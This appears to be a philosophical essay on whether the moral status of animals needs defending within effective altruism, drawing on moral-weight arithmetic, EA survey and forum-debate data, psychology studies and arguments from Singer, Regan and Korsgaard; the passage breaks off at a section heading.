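# Does the moral status of animals need defending in effective altruism?

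## Moral status and the causes effective altruists compare

Effective altruism is a research field and a social movement whose members try to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, and then direct money and careers toward them. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, team members of two charities coined the name in 2012 while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. The charities were Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. The movement includes tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, according to its introduction for newcomers, *Effective altruism in depth*.

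Most effective giving goes to three groups of causes. Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, estimated that effective giving organisations directed about $2 billion in 2025. Roughly 50% went to global health, 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks (including those from AI and pandemics) and 10% to animal welfare. The foundation Coefficient Giving and the charity evaluator GiveWell move about four-fifths of the total, so the split may be a poor guide to what ordinary effective altruists think.

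Global health is the easiest of these cause areas to explain. GiveWell estimates that a charity handing out insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries often spend over $1 million to save a life.

AI safety is work to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe. *Effective altruism in depth* describes the worst case as people losing control of the systems completely. It estimates that a few thousand researchers work on the problem, while hundreds of thousands or more work on making AI stronger. Many supporters also rely on longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are a leading moral priority. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill gives the reasoning for existential risks generally: a catastrophe that ended humanity would kill everyone alive and also prevent trillions of later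 lives.

In effective altruism, animal welfare work mostly concerns farmed animals. Nearly 10 billion land animals a year live and die in American factory farms. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, Americans give about $5 billion a year to pet shelters and $97 million to advocacy against factory farming. The Open Wing Alliance, which donors from the movement fund, has won more than 2,500 commitments from companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

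Global health and AI safety are human-centred causes, in the sense that their supporters usually justify them by the benefits to humans.

### Ranking causes by the good a dollar does

These causes compete because of what MacAskill calls cause-impartiality, the principle that a person should choose a cause only by how much good they can do there. His example is a volunteer doctor on the last day in a poor hospital, who can either operate on an elderly man with prostate cancer or cure two children of malaria. A personal attachment to the fight against prostate cancer would be a bad reason to let the children die. MacAskill thinks people make the same choice from a distance when they pick a charity out of attachment.

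For health charities the ranking runs on years of healthy life. MacAskill set about $100 per healthy year from bednets against $40,000 at the margin of Britain's National Health Service, a 400-fold gap. (The figures are some years old. He put the cost of saving a life with bednets at $3,500.)

MacAskill acknowledges that this measure cannot rank work for animals. Effective altruists therefore fall back on rules of thumb: how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and how easy it is to make progress on. Farmed animals are clearly neglected, but judging the size of the problem raises the same difficulty again. MacAskill estimates that some 60 billion animals die for food each year, and whether factory farming is a much bigger problem than malaria or a smaller one depends on how much one animal's suffering counts.

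### From moral status to moral weight

A being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right; philosophers call such a being a moral patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* stresses that there must be reasons to treat the being well for its own sake. Kant opposed cruelty to animals because he thought it might make people cruel to one another, but that reason by itself does not give animals moral status.

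Utilitarians and non-utilitarians disagree about what follows from a being's moral status. On the utilitarian view, the being's interests count in the sum that determines which action is best. On the non-utilitarian view, we owe the being certain things regardless of that sum, and we wrong it if we ignore those obligations.

The moral circle is the set of beings that a person or society treats as having moral status. The image comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who described concern for others widening from the family to the nation and then to all humanity, and argued that it should widen further. Convergence Analysis' *Moral circles* adds that concern comes in degrees and that circles have more than one dimension, so two circles can differ without either being simply bigger. For example, one person may care about every animal alive today and little about the far future, while another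 cares about humans in all centuries and about no animals.

Animal advocates usually rest the case for moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or pleasure. But a person can grant that hens are sentient and still hold that a hen's pain counts for much less than a child's. Convergence Analysis lists three things that could justify caring less about one being than another: it may have a smaller capacity for welfare, it may have a lower moral status, or one may be less sure that it has any moral standing. A footnote suggests multiplying them. In simple form, the product is an animal's moral weight, W:

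$$W = p \times r \times s$$

Here p is the probability that the animal is sentient, r is its welfare range, and s is any discount for not being human. The result is how much a change in the animal's welfare counts relative to a change in a human's that covers the same fraction of the human's range. In *New Open Access Book*, Bob Fischer describes a moral weight more practically, as the adjustment to an animal programme's estimated impact that makes it comparable.

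Suppose someone thinks there is an 80% chance that a hen feels anything (p = 0.8). They think that if she does, the gap between her best and worst possible states is a tenth of the human gap (r = 0.1). They also think a given amount of welfare matters half as much in a hen as in a human (s = 0.5). The hen's moral weight is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.04.

The hen's welfare range of a tenth comes from an illustration in *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, which Fischer wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. If the human range is 100, representing the difference between a year in full health and no life at all, the hen's range is 10, running from −5 to +5. In a cage she is halfway to her worst state, at −2.5, and in an aviary, a cage-free barn, she is a quarter of the way there, at −1.25. The move gains her 1.25 points, which is an eighth of her range, and an eighth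 of 0.04 is 0.005. So moving 200 hens out of cages for a year counts for as much as one year of healthy human life. Fischer's numbers are purely illustrative, and so are the other two.

Each factor can be changed separately. Certainty that hens are sentient (p = 1) would reduce the number of hens needed from 200 to 160. Dropping the discount for not being human (s = 1) would reduce it from 200 to 100. If s were zero, no number of hens would be enough.

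The factor p includes a philosophical assumption as well as a scientific estimate. Convergence Analysis refers to the probability of moral standing, and replacing this with the probability of sentience assumes that sentience is enough for moral standing. Even those who agree may still have to say how much sentience is enough. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that properties such as sentience come in degrees, so a theory must justify its cut-off as well as its choice of property.

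Fischer pictures the welfare range, r, as the size of a bucket, with welfare as the water. When a being has a small bucket, less welfare is at stake if its life goes well or badly, but it does not matter less as an individual. The size of an animal's bucket depends partly on what welfare consists of. Rethink Priorities assumes hedonism, on which only pleasure and the absence of pain count. Jason Schukraft (2020), in *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species*, describes the rival views that welfare is the satisfaction of desires or the possession of goods such as knowledge and friendship. A fish cannot have some of those goods, so its welfare range may look narrower on the goods view than under hedonism.

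The deepest moral disagreement is over the discount s. Unitarians, including Singer, hold that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in every species, which fixes s at 1. Hierarchicalists, such as the philosopher Shelly Kagan, hold that the same amount matters more in a being of higher status. Schukraft remarks that many conversations supposedly about moral status are really about capacity for welfare. Almost everyone would save a person from drowning before a rabbit, but this does not prove that s is below 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Singer thinks death is very bad for an ordinary human adult but not very bad for most animals. The person has more to lose, which could fully explain the preference even if the two have the same status.

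W fits the utilitarian reading of moral status well, because that reading adds up benefits and harms. It fits the non-utilitarian reading badly, because someone who thinks that caging a hen wrongs her will not accept that enough benefit elsewhere justifies caging her. W also assumes that one should multiply by probabilities, so that a 10% chance of sentience counts a tenth as much as certainty.

### Three claims that run together

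Arguments about animals in effective altruism often slide between three claims:

1. Animals have some moral status.
2. Their welfare has a certain weight against human welfare.
3. Therefore a given share of the money should go to them.

In the formula, the status claim requires only that W be above zero, and the weight claim gives W a value. The funding claim requires much more information, including what the programmes cost, whether they work, and what else the money could fund.

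A donor might accept every number in the hen example. She believes that hens count morally, and she won't buy eggs from caged ones. But she distrusts campaigners' accounts of their own success, and estimates that keeping a hen out of a cage for a year costs $2. If 200 of those hen-years are worth one healthy human year, the equivalent of a healthy human year costs $400. If bednets provide a healthy year for $100, she gives everything to bednets. She fully accepts that hens have moral status, and the weight assigned to them, but rejects the conclusion that animals should get a share of her money.

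Her neighbour is far more sceptical and puts the chance that hens are sentient at 10%. His W is 0.005, and it takes 1,600 hens to match one healthy human year. But he thinks a campaign can free a hen from her cage for a cent a year, so matching that human year costs $16. He gives all his donations to the hens, while she gives them nothing, even though she is more convinced that animals matter.

A non-utilitarian can disagree with the funding claim for a different reason. Some philosophers distinguish a strict duty not to interfere with a being from a weaker reason to help it. A person might therefore think it wrong to cage hens, or to pay others to do it, without thinking that charities have a strong reason to spend money on hens.

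### What "needs defending" can mean

A claim can need defending because it is doubtful, meaning that the arguments and evidence leave real room for it to be false, or because its audience rejects it. Often only one of these is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case close to this subject. Most people take it as common sense that all infants and all people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status, the highest degree there is, and that most animals do not. Philosophers have found it very hard to construct a theory that supports both parts of this view, and according to the encyclopedia's survey none has fully succeeded. The view therefore needs defending in philosophy, even though hardly any other audience would object to it.

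A claim can also need defending because a decision depends on it. How much an argument about moral weight matters to a decision depends on the prices. At the neighbour's price of one cent per hen, any W above 0.0008 favours the hens over bednets, so persuading him to raise his figure from 0.005 to 0.04 would not change what he does. The donor thinks the price is $2, which puts the threshold at 0.16, four times her own figure, so a strong enough argument about moral weight could move all her money.

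Finally, a claim may need defending because its supporters have never argued for it. This is a criticism of the supporters, and the claim may still be true. *Effective altruism in depth* lists animals among those whom impartiality favours without arguing that a hen feels anything, but it doesn't argue that distant strangers matter either. An introduction need not argue for everything, so the criticism would be fair only if the rest of the literature lacked these arguments too.

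These senses call for different responses. Doubt calls for evidence and philosophy, while an unpersuaded audience may need a better advocate, or a different argument from the one that persuaded the advocate. A premise can be left alone if no decision depends on it. Effective altruists certainly disagree about animals. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports an unusually wide spread of ratings for animal welfare, but a low rating could come from denying that animals count or from reasoning like that of the donor with the $2 hens.

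Whether the moral status of animals needs defending in effective altruism therefore involves several questions. How doubtful is it that hens or fish count morally, and how much do they count? Who in the movement denies that they do? Would funding shift if those people changed their minds? Have animal advocates argued for the moral status of animals, or only assumed it? The same questions apply to the premises of human-centred causes, for instance that a stranger's child matters as much as one's own neighbour, or that people who may never be born have a claim on money that could save people now.

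## Where animal moral status is taken for granted and where it is contested

People who run campaigns for hens seldom argue that hens matter. For most of the choices they face they don't need to, and a little arithmetic shows why. Call a campaign's value per dollar V:

$$V = n \times g \times W$$

Here n is the number of hens a dollar helps for a year, g is the share of her welfare range that each hen gains, and W is a hen's moral weight. Suppose one campaign gets hens out of cages for $1 per hen-year. If each hen gains an eighth of her range, as in the earlier example, a dollar achieves 1 × 0.125 × W, or 0.125W. Suppose another campaign gets producers to house hens so that fewer break their breastbones, and each hen gains only a twentieth of her range but the work costs 25 cents per hen-year. Then a dollar helps four hens and achieves 4 × 0.05 × W, or 0.2W. I invented these figures, like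 the others, for illustration.

The breastbone campaign is 0.2W ÷ 0.125W = 1.6 times as good. Because W, the hen's moral weight, cancels, the breastbone campaign is the better choice whether someone puts W at 0.04 or 0.0004. Only someone who thinks W is exactly zero could object, and that person is unlikely to work for a hen charity.

When the cage campaign is compared with malaria nets instead, the result depends on W. At MacAskill's $100 per healthy year, a dollar spent on nets buys 0.01 healthy years, so the campaign does 0.125W ÷ 0.01, or 12.5W, times as much good per dollar. If W is 0.04, the nets do twice as much good as the campaign. If W is 0.4, the campaign does five times as much good as the nets. The two are equal at 0.08.

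Part of W matters again when comparing hens with shrimp. If the same discount s applies to every nonhuman animal, it cancels, but the probability of sentience p and the welfare range r do not. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.01 for a shrimp, and 0.8 and 0.1 for a hen, the shrimp's moral weight is a fortieth of the hen's whatever s is. A shrimp campaign then has to achieve forty times as much per dollar, measured in shares of the animal's welfare range, to match a hen campaign. For a hierarchicalist who ranks shrimp below hens, s would not cancel either.

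Animal advocates do face that question. In Rethink Priorities' *2022 Effective Animal Advocacy Forum Survey*, respondents divided the movement's resources among species. On average they gave 17.1% to farmed invertebrates and 16.5% to farmed fish, ahead of chickens raised for meat (13.1%) and egg-laying hens (12.8%). Dividing resources this way requires some view about what a shrimp can feel, but not about how a shrimp compares with a child.

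Introductions to the cause tend to cover the premise as briefly as the campaigners do. In an article for newcomers to effective altruism, the animal advocate Jacy Reese deals with it in two paragraphs, which mention Descartes cutting open his wife's dog, the primatologist Frans de Waal on how badly people have underestimated animals, and a survey in which 81% of American households agreed that animals and humans have the same ability to feel pain. The rest covers scale, neglectedness and tractability.

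Reese doesn't argue for the step from feeling pain to mattering morally. Most readers would probably grant it, but that doesn't settle how to weigh animal suffering against human suffering. According to a footnote, most respondents to that same survey thought human suffering should take precedence, although 62% still wanted something done about farm animals. In another footnote, Reese recalls a rough calculation that malaria nets and animal advocacy would come out equal if a human counted about 10,000 times as much as an animal. That footnote is more useful than most of the main text to a reader choosing between the two causes.

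### What effective altruists told the 2024 survey

The EA Survey, which has run since 2015, is the best evidence on opinion inside the movement. In 2024, about 1,850 people rated causes on a five-point scale from no resources to top priority. AI risks were a top priority for 35%, global health and poverty for 30%, animal welfare for 21%, and biosecurity for only 15%. Biosecurity still had a higher average rating than animal welfare, because roughly 45% of respondents placed animal welfare below the two highest ratings. According to *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, AI risks and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily since they entered the survey.

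Respondents also divided the movement's resources among broad cause areas, giving on average about 37% to near-term work for humans, 35% to longtermist causes and 24% to near-term work for animals. The animal share is more than double what Moore estimated animals receive. Some respondents gave animals nothing, and a few gave them everything.

People who described themselves as highly engaged with effective altruism gave 29.6% to near-term human causes, compared with 45.8% among the less engaged. Most of the difference went to longtermist causes (38.9% against 29.7%), and animals also got slightly more. The highly engaged may give more to animals because people come to care more about them as they learn the arguments, or because those who cared about animals from the start were more likely to stay. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

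None of these questions was about whether animals count morally, so even someone who answered zero might, like the donor with the $2 hens, doubt only the campaigns. The closest question concerned ants. Respondents leaned towards agreeing that there is more than a 10% chance that ants have experiences such as pain, and on average were neutral about whether the chance exceeds 50%. Those who agreed with either statement tended to rate animal welfare more highly, as one would expect if p drives people's priorities, since anyone who takes ants seriously is unlikely to dismiss hens. But caring about animals could also make people more inclined to believe that ants have experiences.

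### The vote on an extra $100 million

In October 2024 the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, held a debate week on whether it is "better to spend an extra $100m on animal welfare than on global health". Users voted by placing their avatars along a slider on the front page, from 0 (fully disagree) to 1 (fully agree).

The 564 votes in EA Forum's *Animal Welfare vs Global Health Debate Week* averaged 0.70. Only 79 (14%) fell in the bottom quarter of the scale, including 19 at zero, and the other 485 averaged 0.80. On the event's page, one participant called this strong evidence that most people in effective altruism think animal welfare is undervalued.

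I would make a weaker claim, partly because the voters were self-selected. One forum user argued that animal advocates had more reason to vote, even if the week might shift only a few dollars, because their organisations are short of money and depend more on effective altruist donors. Another replied that, even allowing for this, global health is the established and instinctively appealing cause and ought to have drawn more support than it did. Both points seem right to me. The incentive probably inflated the average, but it would take a lot of missing voters to bring 0.70 below the midpoint.

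Voting was also public, and anyone could see the distribution before choosing a position, which can sway people in either direction. One participant who identified with global health felt uneasy about being on the animal side of the slider and regretted thinking of the two groups as rival coalitions.

The larger difficulty is what a vote meant. In Tremlett (2024), *Discussion thread*, where voters explained themselves, a commenter who works in global health came down moderately for animals because they get so little funding. Abraham Rowe, who spent several years on corporate campaigns for farmed animals, voted strongly in favour, but only because the rules let the money be spent over any period. Had it been due within two years, Rowe would have strongly disagreed, doubting that animal groups could use it well. Neither position says much about how much a hen matters. (Others in the thread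 argued over cost-effectiveness estimates, many of them built on Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges.)

David Moss, an EA Survey author, pointed out in the thread that respondents to an earlier survey wanted global health to get more money than animal welfare overall. They also wanted animal welfare to get more, and global health less, than each was then receiving. So a person can vote to give the next $100 million to animals and still think global health deserves the larger budget. The 2024 survey and vote are consistent for the same reason.

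The question for a later debate week, in March 2026, took for granted that other sentient beings matter morally. *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026) proposed a statement about whether a world where AI goes well for humans will, by default, also go well for other sentient beings. People can argue either side without asking whether those beings matter, though hardly anyone would hold the debate if they thought those beings didn't.

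### Activists and philosophers

Some of the sharpest exchanges of the 2024 week were about how people were arguing. One commenter was disappointed that most contributors had an "activist" mindset, assuming their own view was correct and discussing how to act on it. The commenter thought the question called for a "philosopher" mindset, which meant working out what suffering is and how much it matters in humans and in other animals before ranking the causes.

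Ariel Simnegar, whose remarks were among the commenter's examples, replied that an activist comment doesn't show that its writer has stopped looking for the truth. Simnegar had once thought it absurd to spend money on animals that could go to humans, but changed position after years of reading and discussion. Simnegar then published the reasons and answered objections across hundreds of comments, so acting on that conclusion now isn't a way of avoiding the argument.

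The critic accepted that the right approach depends on the question, and gave a case where philosophy would be off topic. Suppose someone stipulates how many shrimp are worth one cow, and asks how to divide a million dollars among a list of animal charities. Challenging the exchange rate would change the subject. As in the cancellation example, once the weights are fixed or drop out, the remaining questions are practical. But the debate week's question compared hens with children, and the critic was right that W belonged at the centre of it. Simnegar was also right that advocates had argued about W at length elsewhere.

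Jackson Wagner similarly complained in Tremlett's thread that the animal side of the movement felt "less truthseeking, more activist" than other parts. Wagner objected in part to the word speciesism, which seemed to imply that a shrimp's life is worth as much as a person's. David Mathers answered that the word means giving humans priority merely because they are human, and that Singer, who popularized it, has never denied that one should save a typical human over a single animal. Wagner then looked the word up and found dictionaries and campaign groups using it in both senses, which suggests that it is easy to misunderstand.

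Wagner also complained that people treat Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges as settled fact. When another commenter asked for an example, Wagner named an online calculator of the harm done by different foods. It uses those numbers, gives their source in a small footnote on a secondary page, and doesn't mention that they assume hedonism. The criticism seems fair, since the calculator uses a contestable value for r without telling readers that it is contestable, but one website can't show how common this is.

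Yet Wagner would probably have sided with animal welfare if only the direct effects counted. Wagner's reservations concerned effects on the long-term future and on the movement's reputation, and Wagner also had some doubts about adding up the experiences of very simple creatures. So at least one of the people who complained about activism was not denying that animals have moral status.

### What the sceptics' silence proves

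Hardly anyone writes a full forum post arguing that animals don't count. One contributor thought this was because the argument that they do count is far stronger. A sceptical reader doubted this explanation. Weak arguments usually go unposted because nobody believes them, but in a few dozen private conversations this reader had heard the belief that animals aren't moral patients more often than any other objection.

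The contributor suggested that people might hold the view because they want it to be true, since it lets them eat meat without guilt and feel sure that money for saving human lives is well spent. They would then be convinced of it but have no persuasive argument to write down. But someone else pointed out that animal welfare researchers also have a stake in the answer, since much of their work loses its value if animals aren't sentient.

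The scarcity of arguments that animals don't count supports the contributor's view only to the extent that people with a strong argument would have spoken up. The sceptical reader gave several reasons why they might not: the people who direct most of the money don't read the forum or don't think much of it, posting there takes a thick skin, and anyone who expects a fierce response may decide that the fight isn't worth having. The contributor countered that if animals don't count, the $30 to $40 million a year then going to them was wasted and could have saved up to 8,000 human lives, so surely somebody would have said so. The sceptical reader replied that most effective altruists can name tens of millions of dollars that they think the movement wastes, but seldom write about it.

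The debate week's records allow a rough check of whether people who disagreed were less willing to speak up. Of the 79 people who voted in the bottom quarter of the scale, 21 (27%) left a comment, compared with 125 of the 485 other voters (26%). Among voters, then, those who disagreed commented about as often as the rest. The check doesn't cover people who stayed away, and commenting takes far less work and nerve than writing a post.

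The conversation may have been less hostile than some sceptics feared. Tremlett had asked users not to push low-effort comments below zero, and another user reminded people that the forum has separate buttons for agreeing with a comment and for finding it useful. Joseph Chu quoted Confucius, who asked after the people and not the horses when the stables burned down. Chu warned that the movement was drifting away from common-sense morality and that global health supporters might feel too intimidated to speak. Chu expected readers to bury the comment, but they voted it up to 30 points, and Chu admitted feeling better about the forum. However, a commenter with a background in global health reported losing more points for criticising animal welfare posts than for similar criticism elsewhere.

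The sceptics' arguments are more informative than their number. Chu appealed to what the average person would find abhorrent. Jeff Kaufman, who voted 0, argued about the size of W. He wrote that anyone who values one human above a whole beehive already has weights a thousand times lower than Rethink Priorities' figure. His argument is about how much animals count, and someone could accept it and give every dollar to malaria nets without denying that animals have moral status.

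So the missing posts are weak evidence that the sceptics have a poor case. Philosophers such as Kagan have defended a higher status for humans in print, and readers can get better evidence by judging those arguments directly.

### Why most people put humans first

Outside effective altruism, almost everyone thinks humans come first. They might believe that animals have lesser minds, which would lower r or p in the formula, or they might give humans extra weight simply for being human, which is a discount s. In *Humans first*, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these explanations. They recruited 2,217 Americans online for six studies and kept 1,919 after excluding people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

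In one study, 250 participants read about mentally impaired humans and chimpanzees who took part in research together. The researchers stated that a human and a chimpanzee at the same level had the same mental capacities, and that all could suffer equally. Two individuals then caught a deadly disease, and participants said who should get the only dose of medicine. Another 253 people faced similar choices in which technology had raised some chimpanzees to human intelligence or beyond.

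| Who needs the medicine | Save the human | Either is equally right | Save the chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired human, equally limited chimpanzee | 77.2% | 20.4% | 2.4% |
| Impaired human, more capable chimpanzee | 66.0% | 20.4% | 13.6% |
| Human and chimpanzee with equal minds, up to above-human level | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% |
| Human, and an enhanced chimpanzee with the better mind | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

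If people valued humans only for their minds, they would favor the chimpanzee whenever it had the better mind. They never did, though they were more inclined to choose it as its mental abilities increased, so species mattered more to them than mental ability.

Some philosophers hold that a severely impaired human has full moral status because humans typically have advanced minds. Caviola and colleagues tested whether ordinary people think this way by inventing an extraterrestrial species, the Atlans. They told some participants that Atlans typically have minds like ours, and others that Atlans typically have minds like monkeys'. The individuals who needed help had the same abilities in both versions. About 55% favoured the human over Atlans when the species typically had human-like minds, and 60% when it typically had monkey-like minds, a difference that was not statistically significant.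 When the choice was between a human and monkeys, 85% favoured the human. This suggests that most people don't favour humans for the philosophers' reason, though it doesn't show that the philosophers are wrong.

Another study varied the species of the rescuer. Participants considered a scenario in which humans and chimpanzees of similar ability were trapped without food, and a single individual could feed only one group. When the rescuer was human, 79% said it should feed the humans, and when the rescuer was a chimpanzee, 60% said it should feed the chimpanzees. So part of what looks like a low opinion of animals is closer to family loyalty. A person can save a human first without thinking that chimpanzees have a lower moral status, just as a mother who saves her own child doesn't think that other children do.

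This is awkward for effective altruists who favour humans, because cause-impartiality requires donors to set aside attachments such as loyalty to their own kind or a personal tie to prostate cancer research. The gap between 79% and 60% is weak evidence that many people also think humans matter more from any point of view. That belief, if someone could justify it, would be an impartial reason to favour humans.

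The preference for humans may also grow with age. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) gave 622 children and adults dilemmas that set different numbers of humans against dogs or pigs. The children, aged five to nine, often chose to save several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a person's. Adults may have absorbed a prejudice, or they may have learned something children haven't yet grasped, and the experiment doesn't favour either explanation. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* likewise distinguishes the testable psychological claim that people put humans first merely because of species from the moral question of whether they are right to do so.

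These dilemmas were mostly about who should live, while campaigns for farmed animals are mostly about suffering, and people seem to judge the two differently. Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025), in *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, asked 149 people whether it is worse to torture a victim and let it go or to kill it painlessly. Participants thought torture was worse for animals but killing was worse for humans. In a follow-up with 161 students and 22 particular victims, from an ant to a chief executive, participants judged torture worse for humans too, though by a smaller margin than for animals, so the finding that killing is worse for humans isn't firm.

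Their final study examined torture and killing separately. After the researchers controlled for how much mind people saw in each creature, species membership mattered a good deal to how people weighed lives, but less to how they weighed suffering. Evidence about what a hen feels may therefore move the public more than the medicine dilemmas suggest. Such evidence won't be enough on its own, because in the survey that Reese cites, most people put human suffering first, and 81% already believed that animals feel pain as we do.

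## Why suffering would count in any species

Someone can believe that a hen feels pain much as a person does and still put the person first, as most respondents did in the survey that Reese cites. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. The best-known argument that it is goes back to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, who in 1789 compared a grown horse or dog with a month-old baby. The animal reasons and communicates better than the baby, so Bentham thought that neither reason nor speech could mark the limit of moral concern, and that people should instead ask of any creature, "Can they suffer?"

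Bentham thought it was acceptable to eat animals. He believed that a quick death did them no harm, because they don't dread the future as people do, but he saw no reason to let anyone torment them. The argument that developed from his view is also about suffering, and a person can accept it without deciding whether it is wrong to kill a pig painlessly.

### Three premises

Singer (1986), in *All Animals Are Equal*, developed Bentham's remark into an argument with three premises:

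1. Suffering is bad for whoever undergoes it.
2. Like interests deserve like consideration, whoever has them.
3. Species alone is not a relevant difference.

If all three are true, a pig's pain matters as much as a person's pain of the same intensity and length.

Hardly anyone denies the premise about suffering. Singer's example is a schoolboy kicking a stone along a road. The stone has no interest in being left alone because nothing the boy does can affect its welfare, while a mouse does because kicking hurts it. Most people think a stranger's toothache gives them some reason to help, simply because it is bad for the stranger. If they deny that a mouse's pain gives them any reason to help, they need to explain why the same sort of badness doesn't count when it happens to a mouse.

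The principle of equal consideration comes from thinking about equality among humans. People differ in intelligence, strength, kindness and even in how much pleasure and pain they can feel, so equality would be false if it meant that all humans are alike. Singer therefore treats it as a moral rule that we should give the same weight to the same interest, whoever has it. A clever person's broken leg doesn't matter more than a dull person's. Singer argues that if greater intelligence doesn't entitle one human to use another, it doesn't entitle humans to use animals either.

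Equal consideration often leads to unequal treatment. A pig can't vote, so it is as pointless to talk of its right to vote as of a man's right to have an abortion. The stakes can differ too. A person may dread an operation for weeks, which a pig will not, but a pig held down by a vet can't know that it will be over in a minute. In the formula for moral weight, equal consideration fixes the discount s at 1 and leaves the probability of sentience p and the welfare range r open. So a person can accept everything Singer says about equality and still think that very little is at stake for a hen, even on its worst day.

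Critics attack the premise about species. Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s while campaigning in Oxford, and Singer took it up to draw a parallel between giving more weight to the interests of one's own species and giving more weight to those of one's own race. The parallel shows that a biological classification can't justify a difference in treatment unless someone explains what it has to do with the interest at stake, though it doesn't prove that species is irrelevant.

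Kagan (2016), in *What's wrong with speciesism?*, replied that most of us aren't speciesists. In a lecture described in Practical Ethics' *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering*, he gave the example of Superman, who belongs to another species but whom nobody considers less important for that reason. Kagan thinks people actually value being a person, meaning a rational and self-aware individual. That may be too generous to most people, since in Caviola and colleagues' medicine dilemmas, more participants chose the impaired human than the chimpanzee even when the chimpanzee had the better mind. But Kagan is right that "persons matter more" is a more respectable claim than "my species matters more", and most philosophical objections to Singer are versions of the claim about persons.

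### The species-overlap argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* considers some of the traits that species might stand in for, including family ties, solving social problems, language and abstract thought, and finds none that is uncontroversially unique to humans. For example, orangutan mothers stay with their young for eight to ten years, and meerkats risk their own safety to stay with sick relatives.

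Suppose, though, that somebody finds a property that typical humans have and all animals lack. The species-overlap argument, which many philosophers call the argument from marginal cases, is meant to show that this would not be enough. With reason as the property, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose that animals' lack of reason justifies giving them little or no consideration.
2. If lacking reason justifies this, it justifies it for every being that lacks reason.
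3. Some humans lack reason, among them newborn babies and some adults with severe brain damage.
4. So we may give those humans as little consideration as we now give animals.
5. But we may not.
6. So animals' lack of reason doesn't justify giving them little or no consideration.

The same argument works against appeals to language, self-awareness or a sense of justice. Animal Ethics' *The argument from species overlap* also applies it to the claims that humans may favour one another because of bonds of sympathy and that we may disregard animals because we are stronger. Neither claim covers all humans, because some have nobody who cares about them and some have no power.

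Singer asks scientists who would experiment on an animal to save many lives whether they would use an orphaned human infant instead. An adult cat or ape is more aware of what is happening to it than the infant is and, as far as anyone can tell, at least as sensitive to pain. Anyone who objects that the infant will grow into a reasoning adult should also oppose abortion, because a fetus has the same potential. That objection also gives no reason to spare an adult with irreversible brain damage.

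The argument is easy to overrate. The philosopher Oscar Horta wrote *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap* partly to clear up confusion about what the argument proves. According to Faunalytics' *Species Overlap*, a summary of that paper, Horta thinks the argument leaves two options. We can keep the criterion and accept that we may treat some humans as we treat animals, or we can drop the criterion and give animals full consideration. Hardly anyone will accept farming disabled people, but logic alone doesn't rule it out. The argument therefore depends on step 5, which rests on a moral conviction.

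A view between Horta's two is that a being doesn't need reason to count morally, but counts for more the more reason it has. The argument doesn't refute this view, but people who hold it have to say where disabled humans rank.

The argument also does not identify what grounds moral status. It removes reason as a requirement, but replacing it with sentience depends on Singer's premise about suffering. The argument protects pigs better than shrimp, because a critic can lower the requirement to the mental level of the least capable human who clearly counts, which a pig will probably meet and a shrimp may not. It also fails against someone who says that the relevant property is being human, since every human has that property. Only the premise that species alone is irrelevant answers that objection.

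### Rights and Kantian routes to the same conclusion

Bentham and Singer were utilitarians, but two philosophers who rejected utilitarianism also concluded, through different arguments, that animals have moral status.

Tom Regan argued that humans, including those who can't reason, have rights because each of them is the subject of a life. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, such a being wants, prefers, believes, feels, recalls and expects things. How its life goes matters to it, however useful it is to others. He concluded that many animals are subjects of a life too, so they have the same inherent value and a right to respect.

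Regan's conclusion is stricter than Singer's. A utilitarian condemns the battery cage because the hens' suffering outweighs the benefit of cheap eggs, and would have to approve of it if the benefit were greater. Regan holds that caging a hen is wrong however many eggs it produces, because it treats her as if her value lay in her usefulness. On a rights view, a violation is still a wrong even when dire circumstances justify it, and it creates a duty to compensate the victim or prevent the situation from recurring.

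Regan's strict view covers fewer animals than one based on suffering, because being the subject of a life takes more than feeling pain. *Animals, moral risk and moral considerability* (Tanner, 2007) examines the requirements one at a time, from beliefs and memory to a sense of one's own future. Regan was most confident that normal mammals at least a year old meet them. Neither a hen nor a six-month-old baby clearly qualifies, but he wanted to give babies the benefit of the doubt, and it would be hard to justify refusing it to hens.

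Christine Korsgaard starts from Kant, even though he classed animals as things and objected to cruelty to them only because it makes people cruel to one another. She agrees with him that humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a good reason to act, and that other animals seem unable to do this. But when I decide that wanting to get away from something that hurts is a good reason to act, I expect other people to respect that reason. I am asking them to respect the concern of a creature that can be hurt, and that concern comes from my animal nature. A pig has the same concern. If I claim that mine is worth respecting for what it is, I can't consistently say that the pig's is worthless.

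On Korsgaard's account, only rational beings can make moral laws, but those laws protect others too, much as laws passed by a parliament of adults protect children. Unlike Kant's account, hers can also explain why a man who sets fire to a cat wrongs the cat, as well as coarsening his own character.

Regan and Korsgaard argue that animals have moral status. Neither gives a figure for moral weight, and Regan would have refused to use one.

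### Contractualism and the complaints of hens

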